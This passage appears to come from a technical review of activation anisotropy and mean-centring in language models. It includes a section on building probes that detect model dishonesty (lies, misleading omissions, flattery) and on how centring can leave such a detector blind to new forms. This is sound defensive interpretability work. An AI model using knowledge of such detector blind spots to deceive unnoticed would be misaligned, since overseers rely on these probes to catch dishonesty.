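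Other studies have found a link in the opposite direction. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that contrastive training with labels made Llama's activations more anisotropic, while training without labels made them less so. The models trained with labels generally did best on the paper's probing tasks. Bernas and colleagues cite work by Rudman and Eickhoff in which training that kept or increased anisotropy could be preferable, and work by Mickus and colleagues on a conflict between uniformity and clustering. In an extreme case of this conflict, if all sad texts had one activation and all joyful texts another, the classes would be perfectly separable, but the activations would occupy only two directions.

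By contrast, *Shrink the longest* (2025) argues that uniformity helps with judging semantic similarity and helps training converge. It also notes that activations form clusters, each more uniform than the space as a whole, and argues that these clusters should be preserved.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. The work reviewed in *Syntactic Smoothing* found gains mostly for sentence comparison, word vectors without context and multilingual tests, but no consistent gains on standard language-understanding tasks. Sentence comparison often relies on cosines, which b distorts, while a trained classifier can ignore b however long it is. Centring can therefore improve cosine comparisons of class means whether or not the model itself would benefit from more uniform activations.

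Making activations more uniform during a run is riskier. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, tried it in models that generate images from text. They removed leading principal components from the vectors for a prompt's tokens during generation, which lowered the average cosine but reduced the pictures to noise. They had more success when they kept the mean $\bar e$ and stretched each token's deviation from it:

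$$\hat e=\bar e+\sigma\,\frac{e-\bar e}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(e)}}$$

A large enough σ made unusual combinations, such as a golden retriever with tiger stripes, appear more clearly, even though the average cosine over the whole space increased. In about a quarter of 500 runs, however, the change moved the vectors away from the prompt's meaning. Language models may respond differently, but the result suggests that it is safer to amplify class differences while a model runs if the shared part stays in place. Steering with a centred class vector also amplifies the differences and keeps the shared part.

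### When the shared direction is the finding

Centring on the grand mean is right for studying how classes differ, but it removes what they have in common. Suppose a study collects activations for outright lies, misleading omissions and insincere flattery, and subtracts the mean over the three. The remaining vectors distinguish one form of dishonesty from another, but the subtraction has removed whatever the model represents about dishonesty in general. A detector built from these vectors could miss a fourth form entirely.

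Recovering the common part requires a reference from outside the set. If m is the grand mean of the K classes and the honest texts match them in genre and format, then

$$m-\mu_{\text{honest}}=\frac1K\sum_c\delta_c-\delta_{\text{honest}}$$

in which b cancels and the average of the class-specific parts remains. This difference needs the same checks as any other class direction, including new texts and held-out forms of dishonesty.

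*The Assistant Axis* provides a real example. Lu and colleagues subtracted a mean to compare roles, and that mean was also one end of the direction that separates the roles from the default assistant. In Kuli's study of speech, the vector for anger likewise had to include some of the direction common to all four emotions, which a map of the emotions would leave out.
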